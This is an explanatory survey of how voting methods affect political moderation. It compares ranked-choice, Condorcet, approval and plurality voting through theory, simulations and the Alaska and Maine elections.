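Candidates also have to please people other than general-election voters. Fiorina recalls in *Whatever Happened to the Median Voter?* that most observers in the mid-twentieth century expected both parties' candidates to take moderate positions. Some political scientists proposed reforms to make the parties more distinct. The theory behind the expectation of moderation assumes that candidates are free to take whatever positions win the most votes, but the people who select and finance candidates may not let them.

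*Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization* (Boratyn and Stolicki, 2026) reviews research showing that the activists and professional politicians who shape nominations and platforms hold more extreme views than the average voter. Many of them prefer turning out supporters to persuading opponents. Under any voting method, donors and volunteers come mostly from a candidate's most enthusiastic supporters. *How to Run a Campaign Under Ranked Choice Voting* (Chang, 2026) reports that campaign staff in Alaska and Portland, Oregon, found their day-to-day work under ranked-choice voting much the same as under plurality voting.

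Ogren accepts that counting donors and volunteers would make loyal supporters more important under every method. He expects the increase to be similar across methods, so the methods should still differ, though the differences would be a smaller part of what candidates consider. He acknowledges that this could be wrong if campaign money buys useful support more easily under some methods than others. Boratyn and Stolicki add a practical reason to change the rules anyway: electoral systems are easier to reform than social divisions or technology.

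Candidates also seem to respond to the voting method despite these other pressures. Huet-Vaughn and Hou (2026), in *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric*, found that candidates' voter-guide statements became less negative after cities adopted ranked-choice voting. However, candidates risk little by writing a friendlier statement, whereas they may lose the support of donors and activists if they change their policies.

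Primaries are a harder problem for voting reform because they can eliminate a moderate before the general election. Gerber and Morton (1998) found that U.S. representatives from states with closed primaries took positions furthest from their district's median voter, while those from states with semi-closed primaries were the most moderate. This conflicts with McGhee and colleagues' later findings on state legislators. If party primaries do favor extreme candidates, a new voting method used only in November will do little in safe seats. Approval voting in an open primary, or a top-four primary followed by ranked-choice voting, would change the incentives at both stages.

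## What models and simulations show about winners

Researchers simulate thousands of elections to find out which candidates each method elects. For each election, they keep the voters and candidates the same and change only the ballot and how votes are counted. The results depend heavily on how the researchers build the simulated electorate.

### How a simulation works

Most simulations place voters and candidates on a line from left to right, or in several dimensions if voters disagree on several unrelated issues. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. For range voting, the program converts distances into scores. For approval voting, it applies a rule, such as approving every candidate closer than average. The program then counts the ballots under each method, records the winners, draws new candidates and starts again, often 100,000 times.

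*The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) gives an example with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 on a line from 0 to 1. If voters are spread evenly along the line, the candidate at 0.85 wins under plurality voting with 37.5%, because the other three split the remaining votes. Under ranked-choice voting, the candidate at 0.4 wins the final round with 62.5%. When voters are clustered near the two ends, plurality voting still elects the candidate at 0.85, but ranked-choice voting elects the one at 0.2.

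Researchers judge winners mainly by their distance from the median voter or by voters' total satisfaction. In the evenly spread electorate, the ranked-choice winner does better on both measures. That candidate is 0.1 from the median and an average of 0.26 from all voters, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 for the plurality winner.

In a polarized electorate, a voting method can score well on voter satisfaction without electing moderates. Suppose half the voters are at 0.2 on a left-right scale and half are at 0.8. A candidate at 0.5 is 0.3 away from every voter. A candidate at 0.2 is 0 away from half the voters and 0.6 away from the rest, which also averages 0.3. If satisfaction falls in proportion to distance, the two candidates satisfy voters equally on average.

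### When ranked-choice voting must elect a moderate

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that ranked-choice voting has a moderating effect that plurality voting lacks. If voters are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and rank every candidate, and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the winner must come from that interval. They call the interval an exclusion zone because a candidate inside it prevents anyone outside it from winning.

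In the proof, unless all the outside candidates are eliminated first, the count reaches a point where only one candidate, M, is left inside the zone. If M still has rivals on both sides, M gets every voter between two points: the midpoint between M and the nearest rival on the left, and the midpoint between M and the nearest rival on the right. The distance between these midpoints is half the distance between the two rivals. The rivals are on opposite sides of the zone, more than 2/3 apart, so M gets more than 1/3 of the votes wherever M stands in the zone.

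While at least three candidates remain, someone other than M must have less than 1/3 of the vote, so M cannot be last. Officials keep eliminating outside candidates until M has rivals on only one side. M then has a majority because M is closer to the center than any of them.

No narrower zone would work, because a candidate at 0.5 is eliminated against rivals at 0.2 and 0.8, just inside the ends of this one. The guarantee is therefore modest, excluding only candidates among the most extreme third of voters, a sixth at each end. A Condorcet method would always elect the candidate closest to the center of this electorate.

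Plurality voting has no exclusion zone. With candidates at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85, the one at 0.1 wins with 45% of the vote, even though the one at 0.8 is inside the exclusion zone for ranked-choice voting. Under ranked-choice voting, the candidate at 0.85 is eliminated and the one at 0.8 wins with 55%. Tomlinson and colleagues show that almost any candidate can win under plurality if enough others are added to split the rivals' votes.

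If three candidates take random positions on the line, the paper's formulas imply that the winner stands outside the zone in about 11% of plurality elections and 4% of ranked-choice elections. As the number of candidates grows, the share approaches a third under plurality and zero under ranked-choice voting.

Ranked-choice voting also has an advantage when few candidates run. If the electorate is symmetrical and there are at most four candidates, the ranked-choice winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner. That limit matches the top-four systems that reformers have proposed. With five candidates, the ranked-choice winner can be more extreme. For example, if the candidates stand at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the centrist wins under plurality with 30%. Under ranked-choice voting, the two outermost candidates drop out first, their votes go to the candidates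 at 0.2 and 0.8, and the centrist is eliminated next.

The guarantee weakens as voters move toward the extremes. At first the zone widens and rules out only more extreme candidates. Once more than a third of voters stand in each outer quarter of the line, the result reverses. Suppose each outer quarter holds 40% of voters and the middle half holds 20%, spread evenly within each section. A candidate between about 0.42 and 0.58 then cannot win if at least one rival stands on each side of that range. Ranked-choice voting therefore stops protecting centrists in the most polarized electorates, which is where reformers most want it to work.

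The theorem also depends on politics having a single dimension. In 2025 the same researchers proved that the guarantee disappears when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, with one issue on each axis. They note evidence that Americans' opinions on different issues are closely linked, which makes a single dimension a reasonable simplification for national politics, though it may suit city elections less well.

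### Simulations based on real voters' opinions

In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (2024), Nathan Atkinson, Edward Foley and Scott Ganz used a large national survey, now called the Cooperative Election Study, to build an electorate for each state. They divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal parts and placed strong Democrats at one end, strong Republicans at the other, weaker partisans next to each, and people who leaned toward neither party in the middle. In most states this produced two large clusters with few voters between them.

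For each election, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz picked four of the state's 100,000 simulated voters at random to be the candidates, and every voter ranked all four by distance. Across 100,000 elections per state, ranked-choice winners were usually much further from the median voter than Condorcet winners were. They concluded that reformers worried about polarization should look to other ranked methods.

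Strength of party loyalty is an imperfect measure of how extreme a voter's opinions are. A socialist who thinks the Democrats are too conservative may call herself a weak Democrat, and a libertarian may feel close to neither party. McCune and colleagues therefore used where people placed themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. Voters in most states then formed three clusters, because many people called themselves middle of the road. The researchers also created more polarized electorates by moving those people toward the party they favored.

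They then dropped the assumption that voters behave ideally. In one version, voters left distant candidates off their ballots, with the cutoff chosen so that about a third of ballots ranked only one candidate, as in real American elections. In another, voters left candidates off at random. In other versions, voters stayed home if no candidate was close to them, or misjudged each candidate's position by up to 0.14. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., in four-candidate elections with two-cluster electorates.

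| Voters' behavior | Plurality | Ranked-choice | Condorcet | Ranked-choice winner's extra distance over Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.101 | 41% |
| Leave out distant candidates | 0.197 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 3% |
| Leave out candidates at random | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.129 | 18% |
| Stay home if no candidate is close | 0.203 | 0.182 | 0.140 | 30% |
| Misjudge positions | 0.212 | 0.141 | 0.101 | 40% |
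| Leave out distant candidates, stay home and misjudge positions | 0.203 | 0.183 | 0.173 | 6% |

Truncation, in which voters leave some candidates unranked, does the most to make ranked-choice and Condorcet methods agree on a winner. In the 100-voter example, Center beats both Left and Right when everyone ranks all three candidates. If the 76 Left and Right partisans rank only their own candidate, Center loses to Left 36 to 24 and to Right 40 to 24. Left still beats Right 52 to 48, so Left becomes the Condorcet winner and both methods elect Left.

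The gap closes because Condorcet winners become more extreme, while ranked-choice winners don't become more moderate. With all three kinds of behavior combined, the ranked-choice winner is only about 10% closer to the median than the plurality winner, compared with 28% under ideal behavior. The results are therefore discouraging for both methods, although McCune and colleagues mostly discuss the implications for Condorcet methods.

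The gap between ranked-choice and Condorcet winners varies a good deal by state. In Alaska's two-cluster electorate, the average distances under ideal behavior are 0.132 for ranked-choice winners and 0.097 for Condorcet winners, a gap of 36.1%. With all three kinds of behavior, the distances are 0.163 and 0.132, and the gap falls to 23%. Michigan's gap falls much further, from 41% to 8%. The paper also gives Michigan's gap under ideal behavior as 0.322, or 32.2%, but the distances in its tables, 0.189 and 0.134, yield 41%.

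Ranked-choice voting and the Condorcet method can elect different winners even when their average distances are similar. In one set of Michigan elections, with three clusters of voters and all three kinds of behavior, the two methods produced different winners about 35% of the time. Ranked-choice voting more often elected candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, while the Condorcet method more often elected somewhat conservative ones.

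How much the methods differ depends largely on why voters truncate their ballots, which nobody has studied thoroughly. If voters leave out candidates they find too distant, the difference almost disappears, but if they truncate at random, nearly half of it remains. A voter on the far left might rank a moderate conservative to keep that candidate ahead of an extreme one. Voters might also behave differently under a Condorcet method, where candidates would have more reason to ask for bullet votes.

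In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion closer to that of Atkinson, Foley and Ganz. They used a different survey, the American National Election Studies, to simulate more than half a million Senate elections under eight methods. Some scenarios included truncated ballots, strong party loyalty or different types of primary. Plurality and ranked-choice voting came last on every measure, including how centrist and how representative the winners were. Condorcet methods did consistently better than the rest and differed little from one another. So truncation alone doesn't erase the advantage of Condorcet methods in every reasonable model.

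None of these moderation results covers approval voting directly, but McCune and colleagues tested Bucklin voting, a ranked method that resembles it. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, officials add second choices at full value, then third choices if necessary. With three candidates, this is much like each voter approving everyone they rank first or second.

In Michigan's simulated three-candidate elections with two clusters, Bucklin and Condorcet winners both averaged a distance of 0.158 from the median under ideal behavior, compared with 0.184 for ranked-choice winners. With all three kinds of behavior, the average distance was 0.210 for Bucklin winners, 0.217 for Condorcet winners, and 0.258 for ranked-choice winners. These results are encouraging for approval voting, but real voters might protect their favorites by giving fewer second choices than the simulated voters did.

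### Spoilers and weak winners in real ballots

Researchers can use ranked ballots from past elections to check how often these problems arise. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* summarizes the largest study of this kind, which covers about 4,000 real elections, including about 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. The researchers also generated more than 60 million elections from the Cooperative Election Study.

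Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* describes how researchers looked for spoilers by removing losing candidates and checking whether the winner changed. They also added an imitation of an existing candidate to see whether the two would split their support. To find fringe winners, they compared each winner's Borda score, the total points a candidate gets from their rank on each ballot, with the highest Borda score in the race.

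Three of the researchers report the main results in *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, which Good Good Good reprinted from The Conversation. Plurality voting produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as ranked-choice voting and was 50% more likely to elect an extreme candidate. Ranked-choice voting picked strong candidates, meaning those with many first choices and broad support elsewhere, up to 18 times as often as plurality voting. The "up to" figures describe the most favorable comparisons, not typical ones.

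Researchers found that ranked-choice and Condorcet methods elected the same candidate in the great majority of real elections. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) reports that Condorcet methods were nevertheless best at resisting spoilers and avoiding fringe winners. The institute still prefers ranked-choice voting, partly for practical reasons.

Voting methods usually differ less in real elections than in simulations. Many real elections have a clear favorite who would win under almost any method, whereas four randomly placed candidates in a simulation often have similar support. Most real ranked elections take place in cities or outside the United States. Condorcet winners rarely lose there, but they might lose more often in a closely divided state with strong candidates on the left, in the center and on the right.

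The Scottish data need particular care because most of those elections filled several seats and parties often ran more than one candidate. The researchers partly corrected for this by keeping only one candidate per party and rerunning the tests.

Ballot exhaustion is a more common problem than a defeated Condorcet winner. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) analyzed 182 elections. They found that most of the flaws theorists warn about were rare, but exhausted ballots often left winners without a majority of all votes cast.

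McCune and Wilson asked how often ranked-choice voting elects the weakest of three candidates, using several definitions of weakness. One definition is having the most last-place rankings. Such a candidate can't win if voters differ along a single line and rank everyone. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last, so one of the outer two must have a majority of the last places. That candidate would lose head-to-head against each of the others, and ranked-choice voting never elects a candidate who would, known as a Condorcet loser.

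Another definition is the candidate with the lowest total voter satisfaction, measured by adding up voters' distances from the candidate. The table shows how often ranked-choice voting elected this candidate in simulations, first with complete ballots and then with each voter having a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate.

| Electorate | Complete ballots | With bullet votes |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster, one issue | 0.2% | 1.4% |
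| Two clusters, one issue | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Two clusters on each of two issues | 2.7% | 21.2% |

Polarization and truncation together make weak winners much more common. Plurality voting elected the least satisfying candidate more often than ranked-choice voting did. Once some voters cast bullet votes, Condorcet methods did so about as often as ranked-choice voting. These figures don't measure how much worse the winner was. When voters form two equal clusters, the least satisfying candidate may give voters only slightly less total satisfaction than the most satisfying one.

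Ballots don't measure voters' total satisfaction, so McCune and Wilson used other definitions of the weakest candidate for real elections. In 401 American races, each reduced to the last three candidates, ranked-choice voting elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score at most once, regardless of how McCune and Wilson scored truncated ballots. It twice elected the candidate who would have finished last under Bucklin voting, in the 2021 Minneapolis race and in a city council election in Moab, Utah, the same year.

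### How satisfied each method leaves voters

Simulations of approval and range voting usually measure satisfaction instead of moderation. Two common scores use the same information. Bayesian regret is the average satisfaction voters lose because the method did not elect the candidate who would have satisfied them most. Voter satisfaction efficiency puts the result on a scale where that best candidate scores 100% and a candidate picked at random scores 0% on average:

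efficiency = (winner's satisfaction − random candidate's satisfaction) ÷ (best candidate's satisfaction − random candidate's satisfaction)

If the range scores in the 100-voter example measure voters' true satisfaction and partisans value Center at 5, average satisfaction is 4.24 for Left, 6.20 for Center, 4.32 for Right and 4.92 for a candidate picked at random. Center is the best candidate, but ranked-choice voting elects Left, which gives a regret of 1.96 and an efficiency of −0.68 ÷ 1.28, or −53%.

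When partisans value Center at only 2, Center averages 3.92, the lowest of the three. Right is now the best candidate, and electing Left gives an efficiency of 50%. Electing Center, the Condorcet winner, gives −150%. A centrist winner therefore does well on the two scores only if partisans find the centrist reasonably satisfying. Published scores are far less extreme because researchers average over many simulated elections.

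In 1984, the political scientist Samuel Merrill published an early comparison of voting methods, using a measure he called social utility efficiency. In one version, 25 honest voters had random opinions of five candidates. Under approval voting, they voted for every candidate they liked better than average. Plurality voting scored 69%, ranked-choice voting 83%, approval voting 89% and a Condorcet method 92%. With ten candidates, plurality fell to 53% and ranked-choice voting to 75%, but approval voting still scored 87%.

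Warren Smith's simulations, published in 2000, added range voting and strategic voters. The table gives his results for one set of elections with five candidates and 20 voters whose opinions were random. Choosing the winner at random gave a regret of 1.50, which can be used to convert his figures into efficiency.

| Method | Regret, honest | Regret, strategic | Efficiency, honest | Efficiency, strategic |
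|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.05 | 0.32 | 97% | 79% |
| Approval | 0.21 | 0.32 | 86% | 79% |
| Ranked-choice | 0.32 | 0.92 | 78% | 39% |
| Plurality | 0.49 | 0.92 | 68% | 39% |

Range and approval voting have the same strategic score because strategic range voters use only the top and bottom of the scale. By these figures, both methods do slightly better with strategic voters than ranked-choice voting does with honest ones.

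The low scores for strategic ranked-choice and plurality voting come largely from how Smith modeled strategy. He named two candidates as front-runners regardless of their support, and every strategic voter put their preferred front-runner first, so the other three candidates could never win. In real elections, front-runners usually have substantial support. Eggers and Nowacki's work with election surveys also suggests that ranked-choice voters have less reason than plurality voters to abandon a favorite, and ranked-choice voters mostly don't know when doing so would help.

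Jameson Quinn, a statistician who worked with the Center for Election Science, simulated more realistic electorates in 2017. His voters formed clusters with related opinions on several issues, and some learned from polls who was ahead. Depending on how strategic voters were, plurality voting scored from the low 70s to the mid-80s percent, and ranked-choice voting from about 80 to 90%. STAR voting stayed above 90%, and approval and range voting mostly fell between ranked-choice and STAR voting. Sara Wolk, Quinn and Marcus Ogren extended this work in 2023, and again rated STAR voting above ranked-choice voting and placed it close to the best Condorcet methods.

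Advocates ran most of these newer simulations. Smith campaigned for range voting, and Wolk leads the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR voting. Their calculations may still be right, and approval voting also outperformed ranked-choice voting in Merrill's older results. But the size of each method's lead depends on modeling choices that outsiders can reasonably dispute.

The most basic dispute is about adding up different voters' satisfaction. As with range ballots, one voter's 8 may not mean the same as another's. Simulated range voters, when honest, also report their satisfaction fairly accurately, which gives range voting an advantage it may not have with real ballots.

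Approval voting's score depends heavily on how many candidates people approve. Merrill's rule spreads approvals widely, because most voters like about half the candidates better than average. If voters approve only their favorite, approval voting scores the same as plurality voting. The simulations therefore suggest that approval voting does better than ranked-choice voting if enough voters approve more than one candidate, but they don't show how many will.

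### What the models leave out

Voters in these simulations prefer the candidates closest to them ideologically, but many Americans vote by party. A conservative Democrat and a liberal Republican may hold similar views, yet a loyal Republican might rank every Republican above the Democrat. Such loyalty makes it harder for a centrist to win second choices or approvals from the other party's voters. The models also leave out experience, scandals, name recognition and money, which often determine who is a serious candidate.

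The simulations also simplify heavily by choosing candidates at random. Real candidates decide whether to run, and many must first win a primary. If party primaries remove the moderates, a Condorcet method has no moderate to elect in November. A method that favors centrists could also lead more of them to run, and simulations with random candidates would then understate its effect. McCune and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that if every serious candidate must take positions near the median, a third or fourth may see little reason to run, and voters would have to choose between two similar people.

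Zhang and colleagues varied the type of primary, but they acknowledge that their model omits endorsements, ballot mistakes, and strategy by voters and candidates. They also warn that voters may not accept a winner who began with few first-choice votes. None of the simulations measures how that reaction would affect hostility between the parties.

Even a method that always elected the median voter's favorite would not produce a legislature of centrists, because the median differs from place to place. In McCune and colleagues' two-cluster electorates, which lie on a line 1 unit long, the median voter is at 0.29 in Wyoming and −0.17 in Massachusetts. Senators who matched their states' medians would be 0.46 apart, more than ten times the average difference between ranked-choice and Condorcet winners under ideal behavior.

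## Ranked-choice voting in Alaska and Maine

Alaska and Maine have the longest records of ranked-choice voting in races between Democrats and Republicans for Congress, but they adopted different reforms. Maine voters approved ranked ballots in 2016 and kept party primaries, so each party still has one nominee on the November ballot. Alaska voters approved a larger package in 2020, with 50.55% in favor. It introduced ranked ballots for general elections, replaced party primaries with a top-four primary, and required more disclosure of campaign donations. In the primary, each voter marks one candidate, and several of the four who advance can belong to the same party.

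If Alaska now elects more moderate politicians, either ranked-choice voting or the new primary could be responsible. Researchers could isolate the effect of ranking by comparing Alaska with a state that follows a top-four primary with plurality voting, but no such state exists. Maine shows what ranking does without a new primary, though most of its evidence comes from one competitive House district. The two parts of Alaska's reform also affect each other. For example, three Republicans and one Democrat can reach the November ballot, and under plurality voting the Republicans would split their party's vote. Ranked ballots reduce that risk, so more Republicans may stay in the race.

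Alaska is also an unusually favorable place for the reform. Reilly, Lublin and Wright (2023), in *Alaska's New Electoral System*, report that about 30% of its voters register as Republicans and 15% as Democrats, and most of the rest belong to no party. Those unaffiliated voters could already vote in the old party primaries. Reilly and his co-authors reason that if the system fails in Alaska, it is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. But success there may not carry over to a state where most voters are loyal to a party.

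### The August 2022 special election

Alaska first used ranked ballots after the death of Don Young, a Republican who had held the state's only U.S. House seat since 1973. Forty-eight candidates entered the special primary. The four who advanced were Mary Peltola, a Democrat; Sarah Palin, the former Republican governor and vice-presidential candidate; Nick Begich, a Republican to Palin's left; and Al Gross, an independent who then withdrew.

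| Candidate | First choices | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 (40.2%) | 91,266 (51.5%) |
| Palin | 58,973 (31.3%) | 86,026 (48.5%) |
| Begich | 53,810 (28.5%) | Eliminated |

Officials eliminated Begich and transferred 27,053 of his ballots to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. The other 11,290 ranked neither candidate, so they were exhausted, meaning they dropped out of the count. Peltola won by 5,240 votes. Her final total was a majority of the ballots still in the count but only 48.4% of those counted in the first round.

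The number of exhausted ballots was more than twice Peltola's margin, but Palin probably would have lost even if all of them had ranked one of the two women. She would have needed about 73% of them, and she received only 64% of the Begich ballots that did rank her or Peltola.

According to Reilly and colleagues, Palin and Begich attacked each other more than they attacked Peltola, who ran a positive campaign and sought second choices. *Evaluating the Effects of the Top-Four System in Alaska*, a review by the free-market think tank R Street, found Alaska's 2022 races more civil overall, so the two Republicans' quarrel was not typical. The quarrel hurt them, however, since more than a quarter of Begich's supporters crossed party lines to rank Peltola second.

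The ballot records also show how each pair of candidates would have fared without the third. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, calculated these results:

| Two-person race | Votes |
|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 |

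Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, but he lost because of a center squeeze. Palin would have lost to either opponent head-to-head. She was a spoiler, because Begich would have beaten Peltola if Palin had not run.

Graham-Squire and McCune found two further oddities. First, Peltola could have lost by gaining supporters. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have finished third and Begich would have beaten Peltola 87,859 to 85,451. Second, by turning out, some voters helped elect the candidate they liked least. If 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would again have finished third and Begich would have beaten Peltola 81,859 to 79,451.

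Palin's supporters could also have stopped Peltola by ranking Begich above their favorite. If 2,582 of those who ranked him second had done so, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won, though few voters could have predicted this.

### Was the result a failure?

Critics of ranked-choice voting treat Begich's defeat as proof that the method is unsuited to electing moderates. Graham-Squire and McCune reply that the race was close and had unusual politics. Most voters seem to have wanted a Republican, but most also rejected Palin. Peltola had the most first choices, and her supporters would have protested if the candidate in last place had won. At the time, Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other American ranked-choice election in which the Condorcet winner lost. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) also describes such a set of ballots as exceptionally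 rare.

The rarity of the center squeeze is a weaker defense of ranked-choice voting when the aim is to reduce polarization, because a reform that brought more moderates into races in divided states could make the squeeze more common.

Still, the election did not produce an extreme winner. Reilly and colleagues class Begich as center-right and Peltola as center-left, and Palin, the most polarizing of the three, lost. Peltola would also have won under plurality voting if voters' first choices had been the same. Begich's defeat is therefore a reason to favor Condorcet methods over ranked-choice voting, but not a reason to favor plurality.

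A different voting method might have changed the winner. In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) used the ballot records to estimate how the same voters would have voted under approval and STAR voting. She concluded that Peltola would probably have won under approval voting, though this was far from certain, and that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about how people would have filled in a different ballot.

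Peltola faced both Republicans again in November 2022, this time for a full term. She raised her share of first choices to about 49% and beat Palin in the final round, 55% to 45%.

### Lisa Murkowski and crossover voting

Supporters of Alaska's system often point to Senator Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican who had voted to convict Donald Trump at his second impeachment trial. Trump endorsed Kelly Tshibaka, her Republican challenger in the 2022 election. Murkowski had lost the Republican primary in 2010 and kept her seat only through a write-in campaign.

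In November 2022, Murkowski received 43.4% of first choices to Tshibaka's 42.6%, while Pat Chesbro, a Democrat, received about 10%. After transfers, mostly from Chesbro's supporters, Murkowski won 53.7% to 46.3%. Ranking widened her lead but did not change who was ahead. The change to the primary probably mattered more, because she no longer had to beat Tshibaka among Republican primary voters.

Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, says in Independent Voter News' *New Research* that Murkowski would probably have lost a closed primary. Before the election, he and three colleagues surveyed Alaskans for *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System*, which examines whether the rules help moderates survive challenges from within their own party.

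In a 2023 study of the Alaska election, Sarah Anderson and colleagues considered three ways the new primary might help moderates: they could advance without winning their party's primary, a different group of people could vote in the primary, or supporters of one party could vote for a moderate from the other. The researchers concluded that the top-four primary creates opportunities for this kind of crossover voting and can improve moderates' chances. Unite America, which finances campaigns for open primaries, paid for the research.

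The August 2022 primary results fit their explanation. Peltola won about 37% of the U.S. House primary vote, while the Democrats running for the Senate that day won only about 9% combined. Many people who voted for a Democrat in one race must have chosen a Republican in the other, and Murkowski was the obvious choice. Under the old rules, voters who took a Democratic primary ballot could not have voted for her.

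Ranked-choice voting let Democrats support Chesbro in November without helping Tshibaka. Under plurality voting, many of them would have had good reason to vote for Murkowski instead, so she might still have won, with a larger first count and no transfers.

### Moderates in Alaska's legislature

Alaska's legislature has 60 seats, which provide more contests to study. In some of them, the top-four primary and ranking clearly combined to affect the result. Cathy Giessel, a moderate Republican who had been president of the state senate, lost her 2020 party primary to the more conservative Roger Holland. In 2022, both advanced to the general election along with a Democrat, Roslynn Cacy. Giessel and Holland received about the same number of first choices, but after officials eliminated Cacy, many more of her ballots went to Giessel than to Holland. Giessel might not have reached the general election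 without the top-four primary, and her race against Holland could have gone either way if voters had not ranked the candidates.

Reilly and colleagues describe a similar result in a conservative district on the Kenai Peninsula. Jesse Bjorkman, a relatively moderate Republican, defeated Tuckerman Babcock, a longtime conservative activist, helped by second-choice votes from an independent's supporters. The researchers think Babcock would almost certainly have won a party primary.

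Other contests did not favor moderates. Several candidates with extreme views won easily in very conservative districts, including David Eastman, a member of the Oath Keepers militia. In 13 races, all the candidates came from one party. The top-four primary eliminated almost no one because only one legislative race had more than four candidates. Its main effect was to let every Republican or Democrat who ran continue to the November election.

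Reilly and colleagues judged that the reform had given voters more choice and produced generally more moderate winners than the old rules would have. From 2020 to 2022, the number of primary candidates rose from 7 to 22 for the U.S. House and from 4 to 19 for the Senate. The researchers' conclusion about moderation depends on judging who would have won under the old rules.

In a later paper, *Assessing Alaska's top-4 primary and ranked choice voting electoral reform*, the same researchers (Wright, Reilly and Lublin, 2025) tried to strengthen the comparison by examining contests between the same candidates before and after the change, surveying candidates about their policy positions, and studying the coalitions that legislators formed. More extremists ran after the reform, but the winners were more likely to be centrists willing to work with the other party. The rematches hold the candidates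 constant but not the voters, since Alaska redrew its legislative districts before the 2022 election. They also test the top-four primary and ranked-choice voting together, so they can't show how much of the change came from ranking.

Reformers also cite cross-party coalitions as a sign of moderation. After the 2022 election, nine Democrats and eight Republicans formed a majority in Alaska's 20-member Senate, with Giessel as majority leader. After the 2024 election, Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans formed majorities in both chambers. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), published by FairVote, reports that voters again elected a legislature led by members of both parties and independents.

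Alaska had coalitions between the parties long before it changed its elections. Democrats, independents and a few Republicans controlled the state House from 2018 to 2022. In early 2023, after the first election under the new rules, a mostly Republican majority replaced them, although it left out the most extreme Republicans. Cooperation between the parties therefore increased in the Senate but decreased in the House after that election. The new rules may help legislators who join a coalition keep their seats, because their party can no longer remove them in its own primary.

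### Ranking without a new primary in Maine

Maine's campaign for ranked-choice voting grew out of its elections for governor. Candidates had won 9 of the last 11 without a majority, according to Reilly and colleagues. In 2010, the Republican Paul LePage won with less than 38% after an independent and a Democrat split most of the other votes. Yet Maine still uses plurality voting in the general election for governor.

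Maine's constitution requires a "plurality" of votes in general elections for governor and the legislature, and in 2017 the state's highest court advised that ranked-choice voting appeared to conflict with this requirement. Legislators then voted to delay the whole system and to drop it unless voters amended the constitution by December 2021. Voters overturned the delay in June 2018. According to the Maine Legislature's *Ranked Choice Voting in Maine*, the resulting law applies ranking to primaries for state and federal offices and to general elections for Congress, so candidates for governor face ranked ballots in the June primary but plurality voting in the November general election.

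A 2025 bill, LD 1666, was meant to get around the court's opinion by rewording Maine's election law. Senator Cameron Reny told legislators that the court seemed to have assumed a voter's "vote" was their first choice (The Maine Wire, 2025). If the vote is instead the whole ranking, the candidate ahead at the end of the count has a plurality. According to a Maine Senate statement, Alaska's Supreme Court has drawn a similar distinction. The advisory opinion is not binding, but a governor elected under the new wording would almost certainly have faced a lawsuit.

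Maine's most important ranked-choice election was the 2018 race in its 2nd congressional district. Bruce Poliquin, the Republican incumbent, led Jared Golden, a Democrat, by 2,171 first choices. Officials eliminated two independents, Tiffany Bond and Will Hoar, who together had 23,427 first choices. Golden gained 10,427 of those ballots and Poliquin 4,747, while 8,253 were exhausted, meaning they counted for neither finalist. Golden won by 3,509 votes, with 50.6% of the ballots in the final round and 49.2% of those in the first. Poliquin sued to stop the count and later to overturn the result, but a federal judge ruled against him.

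Transfers changed the winner, assuming voters would have cast the same first choices under plurality. Golden and Poliquin were the major-party nominees and one of them was bound to win, so the transfers did not replace an extremist with a centrist.

Golden then became one of the House Democrats most willing to oppose his party. In *Does Ranked Choice Voting Promote Legislative Bipartisanship?* (2025), Reilly and Hutchinson tested whether ranking had encouraged this. They counted how often Maine's two representatives joined members of the other party in sponsoring bills, before and after the change to ranked-choice voting. Bipartisan sponsorship increased in the competitive 2nd district but not in the safe 1st. The result fits the theory that ranking affects politicians only when they might need second-choice votes to win.

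The comparison has a serious weakness, because the 2nd district changed its representative and its voting method at the same time. Golden succeeded Poliquin, while Chellie Pingree held the 1st district throughout. The increase could reflect Golden's own politics, the incentives of a swing district, or ranked-choice voting. Reilly and Hutchinson, who works for FairVote, accept that the direction of causation is uncertain, because the states that adopted ranked-choice voting already had competitive elections and many independent voters.

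Maine also uses ranked-choice voting in its party primaries, where it seems to encourage alliances between candidates. According to FairVote, Hannah Pingree came from behind to win the Democratic nomination for governor in June 2026 with votes transferred from eliminated candidates, after she and two rivals endorsed one another. Such cooperation can make a primary friendlier without improving relations between Democrats and Republicans.

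### How often transfers changed the winner

Golden's victory is an exception. Alaska held eight elections for Congress and governor under its new system between 2022 and 2026, and the candidate with the most first-choice votes won every time.

| Contest | Leader in first choices | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska U.S. House, August 2022 | Peltola, 40.2% | Peltola, 51.5% |
| Alaska U.S. House, November 2022 | Peltola, 48.8% | Peltola, 55.0% |
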